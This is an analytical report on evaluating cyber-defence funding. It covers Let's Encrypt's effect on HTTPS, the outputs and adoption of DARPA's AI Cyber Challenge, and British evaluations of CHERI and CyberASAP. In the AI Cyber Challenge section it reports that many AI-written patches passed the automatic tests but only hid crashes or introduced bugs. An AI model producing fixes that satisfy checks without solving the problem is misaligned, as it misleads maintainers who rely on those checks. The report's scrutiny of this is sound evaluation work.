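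The toolkit has a shorter version for funders, the *Practitioner Guide* from CHAOSS, a project that develops measures of the health of open-source software. All four of the toolkit's authors contributed to the guide, though three work outside CHAOSS. The guide adds that some projects have no way to distribute money, and that paying some developers and not others can cause conflict. It also warns that general funding may improve security less than targeted support does. Osborne and colleagues had reported a moderate positive correlation between general funding and good security practices in popular packages. That finding is compatible with the warning but could easily give a funder too much confidence.

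CHAOSS wrote the guide for organisations that want to "demonstrate and/or justify" the impact of their funding. These organisations will be tempted to choose their measures after seeing the results. They could remove most of that temptation by publishing the measures when they award the grant.

In the toolkit, Osborne and colleagues are most sceptical about multipliers, which state how much value or activity each unit of funding generates. One study of the Next Generation Internet programme surveyed 291 projects and estimated that each funded contributor supported a community of about 50 others. But 40% of projects reported outside communities of fewer than ten people, and only 15% reported more than 50. A few large communities must account for much of the average, and some of them may well have existed before the grant. Osborne and colleagues also warn that funders may pick popular projects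 that would have grown anyway. If funders reward high multipliers, projects also have a reason to pursue whatever raises them.

### Let's Encrypt

The use of Let's Encrypt is unusually well documented. Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority, which means it issues the digital certificates that websites need for HTTPS. HTTPS encrypts web traffic and stops anyone on the network between a reader and a website from reading or altering the pages.

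*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate, and that administrators often took over an hour to install one. Most of the paper's authors helped to create the service of the same name, which opened to the public in December 2015 and gives away certificates that software can request, install and renew automatically. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) runs it with money from sponsors. Its funders now include the Sovereign Tech Agency, which is investing more than €1 million in certificates that can withstand quantum computers, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026).

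Outsiders can measure the adoption of Let's Encrypt because public logs list its certificates, and anyone can connect to a website to see which certificate it presents. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates, but only 91 million were still valid. Each lasts 90 days, so a site needs at least four a year to stay protected, and the total issued grows even if no new site joins. The valid certificates covered 155 million domain names, of which about 124 million were in use on servers that answered HTTPS requests.

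ISRG's *10 years* (2025) calls the number of certificates issued "only an indirect measure of value". Counts of active use can be wrong too. Insufficient Coffee's *Cutting over Let's Encrypt's Statistics to Map/Reduce* (2017) announced a new method because the old one had overcounted websites and active certificates. By November 2026, Let's Encrypt had reached more than 750 million websites, according to Newsroom America. Portnoy and Warren's *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 50 million domains for Certbot, a free program that obtains certificates. Many of those domains are presumably among the 750 million, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

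In the early days of Let's Encrypt, only 54% of domains used the certificates they had obtained, and 15% did not renew them, according to *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016). In the 2019 figures, the share in use was about 80%, although the methods differ. Automation seems to have helped sites keep their certificates current. Among the million most popular websites, 2.2% of those with Let's Encrypt certificates had let them expire, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

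### Encrypted page loads

The share of page loads that use HTTPS is a better measure of protection than the number of certificates because it gives more weight to the sites people visit more often. In Firefox, this share rose from 27% in 2013 to 78% in 2023 (Hoffman-Andrews, 2023, *Celebrating Ten Years of Encrypting the Web with Let’s Encrypt*). In Chrome, it rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*).

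HTTPS figures differ between browsers partly because the browsers have different users, but the definition of a page load also affects them. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that in one week, 63% of page loads by American Chrome users on Windows used HTTPS, or 77% if moves within a page were included, such as clicking through Facebook without loading a new page. Reading habits also affect the result. Suppose two people search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted results. The first opens each result in a new tab, so one of ten page loads is encrypted. The second returns to Google after each result, so about half are encrypted.

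The choice of websites to count matters as much. Felt and colleagues found that 87% of the 100 most popular sites supported HTTPS, but only 40% of the top million did, and 10% used it by default. In 2025, Chrome on Linux loaded 84% of pages over HTTPS, or nearly 97% excluding private addresses such as those on office networks.

A high share of pages loaded over HTTPS doesn't mean that people are safe. A user who loads 1,000 pages, 95% of them over HTTPS, still loads 50 without it, and Google's engineers point out that an attacker may need only one. HTTPS also doesn't protect people from dishonest websites. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords, used HTTPS by 2019.

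### How much of the rise did Let's Encrypt cause?

Some of the rise came before Let's Encrypt launched as a public service. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives the share at launch as 39%, whereas ISRG's anniversary article puts it below 30%. If the 39% is comparable with Hoffman-Andrews's Firefox figures, about 12 of the 51 percentage points gained between 2013 and 2023 came before the launch.

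A simple way to estimate the effect of Let's Encrypt is to compare growth before and after its launch. Helme's *The encrypted web is coming* reported growth of around 1% every four months before the launch and around 1% a month afterwards. If the old trend had continued, it would have produced a quarter of the later growth, so the other three quarters would be attributed to Let's Encrypt. But a rise from 27% in mid-2013 to 39% in late 2015 is closer to 0.4 points a month, and using that baseline lowers the share attributed to Let's Encrypt to about 60%.

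Both estimates also attribute to Let's Encrypt any growth caused by other changes at the time. Google's search engine slightly favoured HTTPS sites, the US government told its agencies to adopt HTTPS, and in early 2017 browsers began warning people who typed passwords into unencrypted pages. EFF, a digital rights group that helped found Let's Encrypt, also credited news about surveillance and better server capacity for the growth in 2016. Chrome started labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018 and made HTTPS the default in its address bar in 2021, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). The 2021 change explains little of the growth, because the HTTPS share in Chrome had already levelled off.

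The strongest evidence against a large direct effect on page loads is that popular sites mostly got their certificates from other authorities. In 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 57% of all valid certificates in the public logs, but those certificates secured only 3.6% of new encrypted connections made by people testing the next version of Firefox. Connections are not the same as page loads, but that difference can't explain such a wide gap. Of 94,000 consistently popular sites that had adopted Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously used HTTPS with another authority. For these sites the main benefit was probably lower cost and less work.

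For small sites, however, *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) found that Let's Encrypt was succeeding in its first year at the cheaper end of the web hosting market, where a $178 certificate would have been a serious obstacle. Felt and colleagues found that HTTPS support among the top million sites rose from 30% to 40% between April 2016 and February 2017. They credited the growth among less popular sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that had begun to support HTTPS, some of which used Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt probably had an indirect effect too, because browser makers could hardly have warned people about unencrypted sites while most sites were unencrypted.

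So Let's Encrypt probably caused much of the spread of HTTPS to small sites, but a smaller part of the rise in encrypted page loads. Hosting companies switched on automatic certificates at different times, so an evaluator could test this by comparing changes in HTTPS use among customers of companies that had switched them on with changes among customers of companies that had not yet done so.

### Why free software seldom reports its use

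Most free tools have no public record of use comparable to the certificate logs. Anyone can copy free software and pass it on without telling its developers, and companies often run it on networks with no outside connection. Developers could add telemetry, code that sends them information about use, but users can remove it, and a small team may not want to be responsible for storing the data safely. Osborne and colleagues call data on the use of open-source software "infamously scarce".

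Telemetry from a defensive tool could reduce the protection that a funder wants to measure. A list of hospitals that run an old version of a scanner would be valuable to criminals, and people who use privacy tools to avoid a hostile government may be in danger if anyone finds out. Telemetry could also reduce adoption, if cautious users avoid a tool that reports on them.

Browser developers can limit the privacy risk of telemetry. Felt and colleagues used telemetry that kept its counts on each user's device and sent only totals and times, along with the operating system, the country and an identifier that did not name the user. It did not send browsing history. Even so, only 0.7% of ordinary Firefox users had opted in. Chrome collected data unless users opted out, so it covered a much larger share of its users. An opt-in system respects users' choices better, but volunteers may differ from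 other users, and having more volunteers doesn't correct for that.

For most grants, a survey is a reasonable compromise. An evaluator can estimate what share of hospitals use a scanner correctly by inspecting a random sample instead of collecting constant reports from all of them. If 200 randomly chosen hospitals agree to an inspection, the estimate will usually be within about seven percentage points of the true share, and the evaluator can delete the names afterwards. The main difficulty is getting hospitals to agree, since those with poor security have the most reason to refuse.

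## Did the AI Cyber Challenge produce tools that are in use?

The AI Cyber Challenge, the US prize competition for securing open-source software, left more evidence than most defensive technology programmes because the organisers logged what the competing tools did and anyone can look up whether an open-source project accepted a fix. DARPA announced the challenge in August 2023 and asked for cyber reasoning systems, which find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Forty-two teams entered. The seven top scorers in the semi-final a year later each won $2 million, according to DARPA (2024), and a place in the August 2025 final. The top three finalists then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The planned prize money for the whole programme was $29.5 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

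The challenge achieved the early steps of the results chain. The teams built working systems, and all seven finalists released their code, which they had to do to collect their prizes. "In use" can mean that people other than the builders run a system, or that the builders run it and other people install the resulting patches, and most of the evidence is about patches.

### The final

In the final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had copied 24 open-source projects, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted 63 vulnerabilities in the copies. They wrote most of these for the competition so that they would not be in an AI model's training data. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who analysed the organisers' database and the teams' code in *SoK*, report that each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.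 A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave. It earned up to six for a patch that stopped the crashes and let the program still pass its tests.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number planted as 70 and later corrected it to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. It also wrote that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but the 43 patched are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found.

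The total of 54 combines the results of seven systems, so someone who installs one of them should expect it to do worse. Several were also unreliable. The systems of Trail of Bits, a security firm that came second, and Theori, another firm, which came third, stopped working partway through. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits's 219.4, largely because its system kept running. Zhang's co-authors include Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, and several employees of Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise the competition. These co-authors have reasons to present the competition well, but the paper describes the failures openly.

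DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Infosecurity Magazine called this the cost per fix, but it is not what a new patch cost. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the seven teams spent about $355,000 on computing and AI models, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single user would probably pay less, because much of that money went to several teams solving the same problem.

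### Why the counts of real flaws differ

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the results, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste gives the total as 27. She works for OSTIF, a non-profit that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) asked to help report the flaws to the developers who maintain the projects.

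None of these accounts explains why the counts differ, but the counts seem to come from different stages. DARPA's figure of 18 dates from the day of the results, when it was only starting to tell maintainers about the flaws. The 25 are distinct flaws in the full competition records. The 27 are candidate issues that the security firm Ada Logics later reproduced.

Even among the 27, only some are security problems that the competition solved. The projects don't treat some of them as security flaws. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect errors when it processes a file, so a document that causes an error doesn't count as one. Other projects had changed the faulty code before Ada Logics got to it. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests over 1,000 open-source projects, had already found one flaw, though the affected project had not fixed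 it.

Woeste names six affected projects. Those six account for only 10 of the 25 flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list, while POI and PDFBox, another Apache document library, account for 13. Maintainers may therefore have accepted well under 27 as security flaws. The number they accepted matters more to an evaluator than any published number, though it would still include flaws that somebody else was about to fix.

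### Released code that few people could run

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven finalist systems and concluded that they were still "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than six months after the final. This was despite DARPA's attempt to make the competition realistic by requiring the systems to work on real projects written in C and Java. In its earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), teams had attacked and defended custom programs on a special operating system.

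The main problem was that the teams had written their systems for the competition's cloud set-up, which the organisers closed after the final. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 cloud machines to work on a new project. The systems were also hard to take apart, so a user could not combine one team's flaw-finder with another's patch-writer. A run without spending limits could cost over $1,000 an hour.

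"Largely unusable" is probably a little strong. Four of the teams had published a version or a guide for running their system locally, and Trail of Bits had released one that works on a laptop. Chin and colleagues were also presenting their own remedy, OSS-CRS, a shared framework that lets people run adapted systems on an ordinary server, cap their spending and combine their results.

Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's flaw-finding parts to the framework. This took one person about three days for the first part, more than four days for the second and one day for the third. Building the framework must have taken far longer. Even so, DARPA could probably have had portable systems for little extra money if the rules had required them.

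In a test on one machine, with $50 of AI credits per project, the adapted parts found 10 new bugs in eight projects. When Chin and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one and not yet replied about the other six. By the time of Woeste's article, Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. OpenSSF now hosts the framework, which makes it more likely that somebody will maintain it. But the builders found these bugs themselves, so the 25 vulnerabilities are not evidence that anyone else has adopted OSS-CRS.

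### What the bonus money paid for

DARPA expected adoption to need incentives, so on the day of the results it and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in software that matters to critical infrastructure. Andrew Carney, the programme's manager, told reporters that teams would receive the money in stages if they could show measurable adoption by key infrastructure organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, described payments in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 for each finalist, as the teams "start actually rolling out solutions".

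The scheme ended in March 2026. By then, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and DARPA had awarded $830,000. The publication described the prizes as rewards for finding and fixing flaws, capped at $10,000 per project, a limit Winchell had not mentioned.

DARPA may instead have paid $10,000 per flaw, which would fit the sums better. The $830,000 total is exactly 83 times $10,000. If DARPA paid each team at most $10,000 per project, it must have made at least 83 payments for 30-odd projects, so two or three teams would typically have won money for the same project. That is possible, but neither DARPA's podcast nor the article establishes which rule DARPA used.

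Under either rule, a team could earn the money by running its own system on an open-source project and working with the maintainers, without any hospital or power company adopting anything. DARPA could reasonably defend this, since a fix in Linux can reach far more machines than an agreement with one utility. But the $830,000 measures useful work by the finalists and should not be cited as the measurable adoption that Carney had described. The teams also left $570,000 unclaimed, which suggests that even this target was hard to meet or that they had better-paid work.

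### Patches in open-source projects

The most detailed record after the competition comes from FuzzingBrain, the team that finished fourth. From October 2025 to February 2026, it reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Like the 83 above, the 62 is a count of flaws found. Users are protected from at most 36 of them, and only if they have installed the patches.

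Patching speed varied greatly by project. The developers of CUPS, a widely used printing system, fixed all six reported flaws, while those of BlueZ, which handles Bluetooth on Linux, had fixed none of five. The entries also vary in importance. Judging by their names, two of the six CUPS flaws were in programs that developers use for testing, not in the printing software itself.

FuzzingBrain compiled these figures about its own work, and only about a third of the entries cite a bug report or code change that an outsider could look up. Other finalists have also continued to look for vulnerabilities. According to Woeste, the team 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 in other programs. These totals can't be added to the 83 from the bonus scheme, because the same teams were working on open-source projects in the same months and some flaws probably appear in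 both counts.

The competition's technology is in use, mostly by the people who built it. The maintainers who benefit have accepted patches but have not adopted the tools that produce them. If the builders lose interest or funding, maintainers will keep the existing patches but stop receiving new ones.

### Hospitals, utilities and other operators

Infrastructure operators have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori has agreements with "fewer than five" of them to look for vulnerabilities, its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive, although DARPA had made introductions and briefed industry councils. Some operators don't understand how the systems would work with their equipment. Others think their own security staff are enough, and some are interested but can't get permission. Nighswander called red tape the biggest limitation so far. Theori also sells its system, Xint, to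 businesses that want their products checked, so the number of agreements with operators understates Xint's use.

People disagree about how much of an obstacle cost is. Former finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their open-source tools were far cheaper than general-purpose AI models, on which a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 and get little of value. But they were describing their competitors, and users of the free code still have to set it up and pay for the AI models it calls. Zhang and colleagues note that the finalists could spend hundreds of dollars on each challenge, while a small team of developers needs a cheap tool that runs on one machine.

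Cybersecurity Dive considers the work on medical devices the biggest success so far. Trail of Bits is working with the US health department to look for flaws in devices, and one of its engineers said the project had fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of health-care providers and their suppliers, though he gave no number. The firm built an entirely new system for this work, because device makers usually ship their software as machine code and the finalists' systems read source code. The competition may well have given the firm the money, skills and contacts to do this, but hospitals are not using its second-prize tool.

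It is too soon to call the slow uptake a failure. Carney noted that self-driving cars took years to reach the market after DARPA's first challenge for them in 2004. Evaluators also have no good comparison figure for how often DARPA's technologies end up in use, or how long that takes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reviewed DARPA's record in 2015 but could not determine an overall rate because DARPA had not consistently defined or tracked transitions into use.

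### Simpler tools on the same flaws

An evaluator could estimate what the prize money added by comparing the finalists with teams that narrowly missed the final. Scores decided who got the $2 million, much as they did in Howell's studies of small-firm awards. But with only seven winners, the comparison could not reliably detect an effect unless it was very large.

For a different comparison, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on the 63 planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of them. For patching, they tried two AI agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Claude Code, a general coding agent, patched 33 flaws, and a basic agent designed for security patches patched 31. Between them, they patched 36 different flaws.

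The overlap with the finalists' results is more informative than the totals. Some of these figures come directly from the paper and the rest follow by subtraction:

| Planted flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| By both the finalists and the simpler tools | 32 | 27 |
| Only by the finalists | 22 | 16 |
| Only by the simpler tools | 2 | 9 |
| By neither | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 63 | 63 |

If the figures are taken at face value, the finalists needed more than existing tools for 22 of their 54 discoveries and 16 of their 43 patches. Additionality would then be about 41% for finding flaws and 37% for patching them.

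The true shares are probably higher, because the simpler tools were tested under much easier conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran the fuzzer only on the parts of each project that contained a planted flaw, and gave the patching agents an input that triggered it. They also ran each test three times and counted any success. The finalists' systems had to work out where to look, divide their computers among many tasks and recover from their own crashes. However, a simple agent could patch nine flaws that all seven systems failed to patch, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied the basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Much of what the prize money paid for may have been engineering rather than new methods, which is not a fault if the aim was a dependable tool.

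In the same comparison, two human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check (38%), and 26 of the security agent's 57 such patches (46%). Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Others introduced a new bug or changed the program's behavior in ways its tests did not cover.

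The finalists' systems mostly did better, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues give patch accuracy as 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits, but 32% for Theori and 23% for FuzzingBrain, which both submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two challenges. The competition scored patches with tests rather than human review, so DARPA's count of 43 patched flaws may include some whose patches a careful maintainer would reject. Diecks reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the OSS-CRS team later reviewed 630 AI-written patches and judged 20% to 40% to be wrong even though they had passed the automatic checks. Until that share is much lower, a person has to read every patch, and many open-source projects have nobody with the time to do it.

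### What general-purpose models could do by 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an old model by 2026, so these baselines understate what maintainers could have used a year after the final. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Forescout used a specialised AI tool on ten popular packages of networking code, of a kind common in infrastructure equipment. Its researchers found 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours and estimated that the work would otherwise have taken nine months. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists finding flaws in source code as one of the things defenders can now do with generative AI.

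Somebody would therefore probably have built comparable tools without the prize, and the competition's main effect was likely to make them available sooner. Nighswander's reaction to Mythos was that the finalists had been living in that world "for a while now". The value of the competition depends heavily on the length of that lead. If maintainers fixed all 83 flaws from the bonus scheme, and other tools would have led them to the same flaws one year later, the programme provided one year of earlier protection for each flaw. At $30.3 million in prizes, that is about $365,000 per flaw per year. With a lead of two years, the cost halves. Both figures overstate the cost because they leave out everything the teams have found since March 2026 and give no value to the published code and research.

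The later models are also an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the competition, because it may have influenced them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the finalists technical help and AI credits, and could see what the teams did with their models. Carney said on an OpenSSF podcast that two Google research groups had credited one team's discovery of a flaw in SQLite with inspiring their own work. If the competition helped draw the AI companies' attention to finding and fixing vulnerabilities, then it contributed to what their models could do in 2026, and an evaluator who assumes those abilities would all have developed anyway gives it too little credit.

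## What did Britain's formal evaluations of cyber defence programmes find?

The British government paid the consultancy RSM to evaluate two of its cyber defence programmes and published the results in 2025, whereas most of the evidence on the AI Cyber Challenge comes from its organisers, its competitors and the trade press. Digital Security by Design, run by the national research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), paid for a new kind of computer processor. CyberASAP, funded by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), helps academics turn security research into products and companies. RSM found that both programmes had delivered most of what they promised, but it had no estimate of how many attacks either had prevented.

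### How CHERI blocks memory errors

Programs in C and C++, two old and widely used languages, keep track of data with pointers, which are references to places in memory. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is little more than a number, and a faulty program can use it to reach data it should not touch. For example, a program might set aside space for 100 characters and receive 120 from an attacker. If the program doesn't check the length, it writes the last 20 over whatever comes next in memory, which may let the attacker take control of the machine.

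CHERI is a processor design from the University of Cambridge that replaces pointers with "capabilities". A capability holds a memory location and limits on what the program may do there, and the processor enforces those limits. In the example, CHERI would stop the program at the 101st character. It can also divide a program into compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one cannot easily reach the others. Compartmentalisation was less mature than the memory protection, according to DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024).

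The share of flaws CHERI would block is less clear. In UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), RSM writes that memory errors make up around 70% of reported vulnerabilities, but it writes in one place that CHERI can deal with 70% of known memory errors and in another that CHERI can deal with all of them. If memory errors are 70% of all flaws, CHERI would block 70% of flaws if it stops every memory error and 49% if it stops only 70% of them. Attacks might fall by much less in either case, since attackers could still use stolen passwords.

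The case for public money was that chip makers would not build hardware that had no software, programmers would not write software for hardware that did not exist, and customers were not asking for either. The government therefore committed £70 million in 2019 and expected at least £117 million more from industry. More than half of the public money, £37.5 million, went to a project led by the chip designer Arm to build a prototype called the Morello board.

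### Jobs, degrees and co-investment

Arm and its partners built the board, and researchers formally verified its design. By most of the programme's own targets, the results were excellent:

| Measure | Target | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs | 100 | 405 |
| Private co-investment | £117 million | £238 million |
| Money from other parts of government | £6 million | £30 million |
| Postgraduate degrees | 30 | 54 |
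| Companies that rated the Morello board positively | 200 | Missed |
| Private research spending by 2027 | £800 million | £238 million so far |

Several of these successes look weaker on closer inspection. RSM itself says it is unclear how many of the 405 jobs are additional, since unemployment was low and skilled engineers would probably have found other work. It also expects the jobs to add about £29.6 million to the economy. That figure is 405 multiplied by £73,118, the average output per worker in the smallest cyber security firms, so it doesn't measure what these workers produced.

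The original target was 30 research degrees (PhDs and MPhils). The 54 degrees consist of 23 PhDs and 31 master's degrees, some unfinished, so the programme missed that target unless at least seven of the master's degrees were MPhils. The extra £30 million from other departments suggests that officials had confidence in CHERI, as RSM argues, but it also counts towards CHERI's cost to taxpayers, which had reached about £100 million.

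The private co-investment figure needs the most careful interpretation. About £102 million of it was "accompanying" money, mostly Arm's spending on the Morello board, and companies pledged another £4.4 million to funded projects. The remaining £132 million or so was "aligned", meaning that companies spent it on related work that the programme is supposed to have prompted. Without the aligned money, the total is about £107 million, below the target.

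Some of the aligned spending would probably have happened anyway. DARPA had supported CHERI since 2010, and Arm had worked with the Cambridge team since 2014, so industry was interested before the programme began. Codasip, a processor company counted among the aligned investors, developed its CHERI design without programme funding and, according to UKRI, in response to a customer. The total also includes £1.7 million to £2.8 million for staff time at organisations that received Morello boards, which UKRI calculated by multiplying 540 months of work by typical programmers' pay. But several companies known to have invested heavily would not disclose how much, so the true total may be higher.

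### No CHERI chips on sale by July 2025

The programme had much less success with adoption. Under its business case, Arm, which dominates the design of phone processors, would include CHERI in a standard design, and phone makers and the major operating systems would then spread it to a huge market. RSM judged this route unlikely in the medium term, and people it interviewed said Arm had postponed its plans for CHERI. Arm says it remains interested.

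The main obstacle was the cost of changing existing software. UKRI claims in its own summary of results that moving software to CHERI requires changes to less than 0.1% of the code, yet RSM calls the work needed for a phone system "prohibitive". Both could be true, because 0.1% of a system with 100 million lines of code is 100,000 lines, and developers would also have to recompile and test the rest. CHERI would also take up chip space that phone makers could use for features their customers ask for, according to DSIT's research on CHERI adoption.

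Microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in industrial controls, sensors and medical devices, are a more promising route because they often run much less legacy software. Microsoft announced a CHERI design for microcontrollers in September 2022. The programme's original plan had stalled, so its managers changed course and paid the chip developer lowRISC to build test boards based on Microsoft's design. One of these boards, Sonata, costs about £340. RSM credits this work with prompting companies to plan commercial chips.

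Codasip announced the first commercial version of CHERI in October 2023, but it was not yet on sale when RSM finished its evaluation. SCI Semiconductor and Secqai had also announced CHERI chips. UKRI expected the first products to reach the market by the end of 2025 or early 2026. Those dates have now passed, so a follow-up evaluation could ask each company how many chips it has sold and which devices contain them. Until then, the announcements, like software releases, are weak evidence of adoption.

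Because no products were in use, RSM describes the programme's effect on attacks as "yet to be realised". Its chapter on the subject mostly reports national survey data. The share of British businesses that reported a breach or attack rose from 39% in 2022 to 50% in 2024. These figures show that there is a problem, but they can't be used to judge whether CHERI will solve it.

RSM also repeats a claim that CHERI could have reduced or prevented the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. But stopping a faulty program does not necessarily keep the rest of the computer running. That would depend on CHERI's compartments, which are the less mature part of the technology.

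### Contribution analysis without a comparison group

RSM and UKRI agreed at the start not to look for a comparison group. They expected too few projects for a statistical comparison, which is a fair reason when most of the money goes to a single prototype. They also believed that the industry would not produce such hardware unaided and that rejected applicants could not do similar work. These beliefs are guesses about what would have happened without the programme, which an evaluation should test. Microsoft later did its microcontroller work without programme funding, although it was a partner in the programme and may have acted on what it learned there. Software makers can also avoid many memory errors without new chips by using safer languages such as Rust, as Google has done in Android.

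RSM used contribution analysis instead of a comparison. In this method, the evaluator writes down the steps by which a programme should lead to a result, lists other possible explanations, gathers evidence on each step and judges whether the programme made a difference. The method works well for finding the step at which a plan failed, as RSM did with the Arm route, but it doesn't measure the size of an effect. The answer also depends heavily on whom the evaluator asks. Of the 25 people RSM interviewed in the final round, 21 had received awards from the programme.

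RSM extended the method in DSIT's *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025). CyberASAP has taken a new group of academic teams each year since 2017. Over about a year, the teams define a product, find out whether customers want it and build a proof of concept. Expert panels decide which teams move on to the next stage. By early 2025, the programme had cost £9.8 million. Its participants had formed 34 companies, which had raised about £40 million from outside investors.

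RSM tested four claims, each against the alternative that other factors explained the result:

- A: CyberASAP gives academics skills they need to turn an idea into a viable product.
- B: It gives them skills and confidence they need to start a company.
- C: It helps them attract investment.
- D: It helps their companies survive.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

RSM judged these claims using process tracing, a method for working out what caused a single event from the evidence it left. An evaluator asks how much a piece of evidence would support the claim if found, and how much its absence would count against the claim. The examples here are invented, and all concern the claim that CyberASAP led one researcher to start a company.

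| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | The researcher praises the training |
| Hoop | The claim survives but remains unproven | The claim fails | The researcher joined CyberASAP before starting the company |
| Smoking gun | Strong support | Little changes | In an email from the time, the researcher writes that a CyberASAP session changed their mind about starting a company |
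| Double decisive | Strong support, and rival explanations fail | The claim fails | University minutes show that it approved the company only because the team had finished CyberASAP |

RSM described the evidence for claims A, B and C as a "smoking gun" and the evidence for D as a "straw in the wind". The label for D seems right, but "smoking gun" seems too generous for the other three, because it means evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. RSM relied largely on interviews and surveys in which participants, investors and university staff spoke well of the programme, and people often speak well of free training even if they would have managed without it. Some testimony was more specific. For example, some participants said that their software would have remained an internal university tool, but this is still an opinion, given after the event, about what would have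 happened without the programme.

RSM also seems to have misapplied the tests, which are meant to judge whether a piece of evidence is necessary or sufficient to establish a claim, not whether a programme is necessary for an outcome. It argues, for instance, that CyberASAP is "not necessary" for starting a company but is influential enough to count as a smoking gun. A programme could be essential to a company's success but leave only weak evidence of this, or it could make a small difference that a single email proves.

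### How interviews became 94% confidence

RSM then turned its judgements into numbers with Bayesian updating, a way of revising a probability as evidence comes in. It starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a Bayes factor for each piece of evidence:

Bayes factor = chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

A factor of 1 changes nothing. A factor of 3 turns even odds into odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

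DSIT's evaluation gives a fixed scale for converting ratings into chances. If RSM rated the evidence "strong", the top number in the fraction is 75%. "Moderate to strong" gives 67.5%, and "moderate" gives 60%. The bottom number depends on how much RSM thought CyberASAP had contributed. It is 25% for a strong contribution, 32.5% for moderate to strong and 40% for moderate. Claim A rests on three statements:

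| Statement | Evidence | Contribution | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams refined their ideas into products | Strong | Strong | 75 ÷ 25 = 3 |
| Researchers gained commercial skills | Strong | Moderate to strong | 75 ÷ 32.5 ≈ 2.31 |
| Teams learned from one another | Moderate | Strong | 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4 |

Multiplying the three factors gives about 16.6. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of the claim become 16.6 to 1. That is a probability of 94% (16.6 ÷ 17.6), which is the confidence RSM reports. The same method gives 92% for claim B.

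The arithmetic is right, but the answer is too confident because multiplying the factors treats the three statements as independent. They rest on interviews with many of the same people about the same programme. If all three mostly reflect one general good impression, only one factor of 3 is justified, and the answer is 75%. A reader who initially gave the claim a 20% chance would then reach 43%.

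Every statement on the scale also raises confidence, because even the weakest combination, moderate evidence of a moderate contribution, has a factor of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. An evaluator who split a claim into ten such statements would reach 98% without any strong evidence. The calculation is partly circular too, because the chance of a false positive comes from RSM's own view of how much the programme contributed, which is what the calculation is meant to test.

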